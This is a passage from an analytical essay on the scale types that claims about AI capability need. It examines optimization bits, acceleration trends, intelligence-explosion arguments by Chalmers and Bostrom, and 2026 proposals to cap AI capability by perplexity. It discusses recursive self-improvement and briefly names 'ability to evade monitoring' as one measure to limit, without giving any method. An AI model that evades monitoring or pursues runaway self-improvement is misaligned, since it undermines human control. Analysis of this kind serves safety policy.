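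Claims about gaps can also be less precise than they look. Suppes and Zinnes consider three items numbered 1, 1.5 and 3, where we have observed only which gap is larger. If we keep the first two numbers, the third could be anything above 2. If the items were AI systems, we could therefore know that the best system's lead over the second is larger than the second's lead over the third, but not how much larger. But with 20 or more items and no extreme gaps, the order of the gaps nearly determines the numbers.

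### The same claims as probabilities

We can restate any comparison of bits as a comparison of probabilities. Let *P* be the baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as the one a system reached. If A has three more bits than B, then A's *P* is an eighth of B's. If A has twice as many bits as B, then A's *P* is the square of B's.

| B's bits | B's probability | With three more bits | With twice the bits |
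|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 64 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 8,192 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 8,388,608 | about 1 in 1.1 trillion |

A system with three more bits than B is always 8 times less likely to be matched by chance than B is. Matching it is as unlikely as matching B once and then correctly calling three coin tosses. Matching a system with twice B's bits is as unlikely as matching B twice in a row, so the factor depends on how many bits B has, and it ranges from 8 in the first row to about a million in the last.

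People who share a baseline and a ranking can accept both restatements even if they disagree about whether 20 bits is "twice as hard" as 10. Their disagreement is then only about the word "hard", so it is better to publish the probabilities.

When a system's results vary, its expected number of bits corresponds to the geometric mean of the probabilities of matching each result by chance. Suppose a system is equally likely to get a result that chance would match half the time or one that chance would match an eighth of the time. These results count as 1 bit and 3 bits, so the system averages 2 bits, which corresponds to 1/4, the geometric mean of 1/2 and 1/8. Averaging the probabilities directly would give about 0.31, or about 1.7 bits.

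### Results and effort

All of these claims concern results, but people often say that a system "optimizes twice as hard" when they mean that it searches twice as much. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that the measure leaves out the number of trials, including how many must happen in sequence, and suggested calling it a "factor" instead of a power. Another commenter distinguished power from effort. Power is what you observe when other minds affect the world and you don't care how they search. Effort depends on the particular searcher and is roughly the number of rounds of search times the resources each round uses.

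Effort is much easier to measure. Running one computation after another adds their operations, just as laying rods end to end adds their lengths, so "A used twice as much computation as B" is meaningful without any baseline or ranking. But that claim implies little about results. In best-of-*N* selection, doubling the number of draws adds only one bit to log *N*, and a system with a better method may need fewer draws.

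A claim can use effort for the ratio and results only for the order. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. To check this, we need to know when two models are equally capable, but not how much more capable one model is than another, so an ordinal scale of capability is enough. The factor of six is a ratio between amounts of computation. If the trend holds for two years, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would then take about 3 × 10²⁴.

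Formulas that connect effort to results can give different answers in different units. Suppose capability is claimed to be proportional to the logarithm of training computation. For models trained with 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, the base-10 logarithms are 24 and 26, so the second model would be 1.08 times as capable. If we count computation in units of 10²⁰ operations, the logarithms are 4 and 6, and it would be 1.5 times as capable. Suppes and Zinnes reject such formulas for this reason when both quantities are on ratio scales. The claim that each tenfold increase in computation adds the same amount of capability doesn't depend on the unit of computation, but it requires an interval scale of capability.

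### Is progress accelerating?

Suppose the best system scores 10 one year, 20 the next and 40 the year after. The gains are 10 and then 20, so progress seems to be accelerating. If the scale is only ordinal, we may replace these numbers with any others in the same order.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 10 | 20 | 40 | 10, then 20 |
| Base-2 logarithms | 3.32 | 4.32 | 5.32 | 1, then 1 |
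| Another relabelling | 10 | 30 | 40 | 20, then 10 |

The same three systems show acceleration, steady progress or a slowdown, depending on the row. An interval scale permits only changes of zero and unit, which leave the second gain at twice the first, so the last two rows aren't permissible.

Published claims of acceleration therefore depend on how the scores are spaced. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the group's capability index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, speeding up in April 2024. Epoch AI also estimates a trend of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length. Dividing one rate by the other cancels the index's arbitrary zero and unit, but the ratio still depends on the response curve used to space the scores.

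The time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, rests on different assumptions, and its growth also sped up in 2024, by 40%. If we plot it in minutes, even steady doubling looks like acceleration, because the gaps between 10, 20 and 40 minutes (the first row of the table) grow. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses the logarithm instead, and finds acceleration in three of the four metrics it examines. On a logarithmic plot, acceleration means that the doubling time has shortened. That is a definite fact about task lengths, because time has a ratio scale. To conclude that capability accelerated, we also have to assume that each doubling is an equal step in capability.

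We can compare two developers' speeds even if we know only the order of the levels they reach. Suppose one developer takes 24 months to get from the level of one reference model to the level of another, and a rival takes 12 months. Because both covered the same stretch, the rival was twice as fast over it, however we number the levels. Knowing the order is not enough to measure acceleration. Acceleration compares a developer's progress over one stretch with its progress over a later one, so we also need to know how the lengths of the two stretches compare.

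Ho and colleagues propose watching capability scores for a sudden acceleration, as a warning that AI systems have begun to automate AI research. In simulated data, their method reliably detected a twofold speed-up within two to three months. Such a warning would be useful, but anyone who saw an acceleration in real scores would have to check whether it appeared only because the index stretches that part of the range.

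### Arguments about an intelligence explosion

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that machines more intelligent than people could design even more intelligent ones, and that this could continue until machines far surpass us. The argument relies on a *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

If "proportionate" means that the level of one quantity is a constant multiple of the level of the other, both quantities need ratio scales. Suppes and Zinnes give an example that applies here. Suppose two systems have intelligence 1 and 2 and design ability 2 and 4, so design ability is twice intelligence in both. Interval scales allow us to add 1 to every value, which makes intelligence 2 and 3 and design ability 3 and 5. Design ability is then 1.5 times intelligence in the first system and 1.67 times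 in the second.

Percentages also depend on where zero is on the scale, as with Altair's growth rate, so scores of 100, 110 and 121 don't show that each machine is 10% more intelligent than the last.

Chalmers can avoid this by comparing improvements instead of levels. The gains are 10 and 11 wherever we put the zero, so "each improvement is 10% larger than the one before" is meaningful on an interval scale, and it still implies exponential growth. An ordinal scale isn't enough. "Each machine can design a better one" is meaningful on an ordinal scale, but an endless series of better machines can stay below some level.

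Chalmers describes superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, which compares two gaps. The conclusion could instead be that machines will be able to do some named task, which is meaningful with only an order. The argument for that conclusion would still need more than an order, because it has to rule out improvements that shrink too fast for machines to reach that level, and this means comparing the sizes of improvements.

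Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives a formula for the speed of such a process:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

"Optimization power" here means design effort weighted by its quality, and this definition doesn't use Yudkowsky's bits. Recalcitrance, or how strongly a system resists improvement, is that effort divided by the gain in score. Suppose designers apply 10 units of effort each year and the scores are again 10, 20 and 40. Recalcitrance then falls from 1 to 0.5, so intelligence seems to be getting easier to improve. With the logarithms of the scores, recalcitrance is 10 in both years, and with the other relabelling it doubles from 0.5 to 1.

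Without specifying how far apart levels of intelligence are, we can't use the formula to determine whether improvement is getting harder. Bostrom acknowledged that the formula is only qualitative until someone specifies how to quantify its three terms. It still expresses the reasonable idea that more effort or less resistance means faster progress. Weighting effort by quality complicates matters further, because an AI designer's weight presumably depends on its intelligence, and so on the scale we were trying to define.

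Whether a score becomes infinite can depend on the choice of scale. Suppose a system improves its own design so that its intelligence *I* grows at the rate *I*² per year, starting from 1. Then *I* = 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite after one year. If we use 1 − 1/*I* instead, the score rises steadily from 0 to 1 over that year. On either scale, the system passes every finite level of *I* within a year. The dispute should be about whether that is possible, which doesn't depend on the scale we use.

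The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes the growth assumptions behind these arguments. He argues that good ideas become harder to find. Keeping up the pace of chip improvement, for instance, took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. He also argues that a process can only go as fast as its slowest essential part, that physical limits stop exponential growth, and that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings.

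Thorstad's chess argument depends on how we measure strength. Elo ratings of 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000 are equally spaced, but each step multiplies the odds of winning by 10. If we measure strength by odds, the same players are at 1, 10 and 100, and the linear gain becomes exponential. Someone who believes in an intelligence explosion can accept all of Thorstad's chess data and still prefer to measure strength by odds. His argument about chips is stronger because researchers and transistors can both be counted. It shows diminishing returns in chips alone, but does so whatever scale we use for intelligence.

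Chalmers had considered diminishing returns, and replied that even among humans, small differences in design ability seem to lead to large differences in what gets designed. Alan Turing helped invent the computer, and an average person would have invented nothing comparable. But the difference in ability and the difference in designs are on different scales with no shared unit, so we can't call one small relative to the other. We can say that a modest change in the designer took the result past an important threshold, but we can't infer that the next change will do the same.

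A better reply is to accept that ideas get harder to find and ask whether research effort can grow fast enough to compensate. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought developed this argument for AI software in 2025. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Progress speeds up if doubling the total research effort more than doubles efficiency, and slows down if it less than doubles efficiency. Efficiency is measured by the computation needed to reach a given level of capability, so the condition for speeding up is meaningful even if capability is only ordinal. Whether that condition holds is an empirical question. If it does, efficiency would explode, but this wouldn't establish how much capability would increase.

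### A limit based on perplexity

Scale types became relevant to policy in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Under their proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the limits would loosen over time, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be or who would check compliance. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

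The suggested measure is *perplexity*, which is lower the better a model predicts text. At each step, a language model gives probabilities to the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average surprisal of the tokens that actually come next. If a model gives two such tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their surprisals are 1 and 3 bits, the average is 2 bits, and the perplexity is 2² = 4, as if the model were guessing among four equally likely options.

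A week earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that training a better predictor is the source of the intelligence that other techniques harness. He wants developers to use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the scores of OpenAI's own models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest.

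Perplexity measures prediction, not optimization. Its bits come from the probabilities a model gives to text someone else has written, whereas bits of optimization come from the baseline probability of a result the system brings about. Perplexity involves no ranking of outcomes, and a model could predict text superbly without ever steering anything.

A cap requires only that we can rank models, so "Don't train a model with a lower loss than today's best" is meaningful whether we state it in perplexity or log-perplexity. It effectively caps capability only if models with lower loss are more capable, which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disputes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, but notes that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and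 solve science problems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, gives these figures for OpenAI's models, with capability measured by an index called AECI.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have barred GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scores higher on the index. This objection depends only on the order of the scores, not on the spacing between them. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. That stage trains a model to achieve results, so a limit on loss leaves out the part of training closest to optimization.

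Kaplan's other two objections, as oaoage summarizes them, are that developers could change the score through how they train the model or format the test, and that a cap would push them toward reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, illustrate the first objection with a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable and still score poorly. If one token in 1,000 contains a Z and the model gives each of those a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰, those tokens alone add 0.2 bits to the average. Larsen and colleagues still think a cap on perplexity would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing development.

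Comparing losses between companies is harder still. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the score depends on the data and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If a text takes 1,000 bits to encode, cutting it into 1,000 tokens gives a loss of 1 bit per token, and cutting it into 800 gives 1.25. Each company also tests on its own code, so Kaplan would compare only the slopes of their curves. Comparing slopes assumes that a change of test adds the same constant to every loss. But if half the tokens in one company's test are boilerplate that every model predicts perfectly, the boilerplate halves both its losses and its slopes. The ratio of a company's later slope to its earlier one stays the same whether a change of test adds a constant to every loss or scales every loss by the same factor.

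*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports a ratio of this type. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This ratio is meaningful as a claim about prediction, since surprisal has a definite unit and the test data stayed the same. Mowshowitz mentions Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, but doubts it. The ratio would be meaningful as a claim about capability only if equal drops in loss were equal steps in capability. The table is evidence against that, because capability rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while the loss barely changed.

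The same requirement applies to any rule that sets a pace, such as a maximum drop in loss per year or a series of equally spaced limits. Percentages also need a zero point. Larsen and colleagues report that Pachocki lists an unknown floor among the difficulties, meaning that nobody knows the lowest loss any model could reach. Going from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the remaining error if the floor is 0.6, but only a third if it is 0.5.

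Estimating how much a cap would slow progress also means comparing gaps. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, at a fixed perplexity, the capability index of openly released reasoning models still rises 52% as fast as it does for the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A cap would then at most roughly halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies' models, which Ivanov calls far from certain. Saying that the speed would halve assumes that the index is an interval scale.

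The phrase "relative to people" is the hardest part of the proposal to measure. The natural approach is to use human performance as the baseline and measure how rarely people do as well. Yudkowsky notes in *Measuring Optimization Power* that people do something like this informally when they give a machine no credit for solutions that seem obvious to them. A result that one expert attempt in a million matches would score about 20 bits. But once systems produce results that no person has ever matched, we can't estimate the probability, so the measure can't distinguish slightly superhuman systems from vastly superhuman ones, which is the range where the limits are supposed to apply. A limit set by a reference model or a specific task avoids this problem, because we only need to know which side of it a system is on.

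Pachocki never proposed using perplexity alone, and Kaplan also wants several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Merging these into one score would raise all the problems of aggregation, but developers can instead set a separate limit on each measure and require a model to stay below every one. Then nobody has to decide how many points of capability offset a given ability to evade monitoring.
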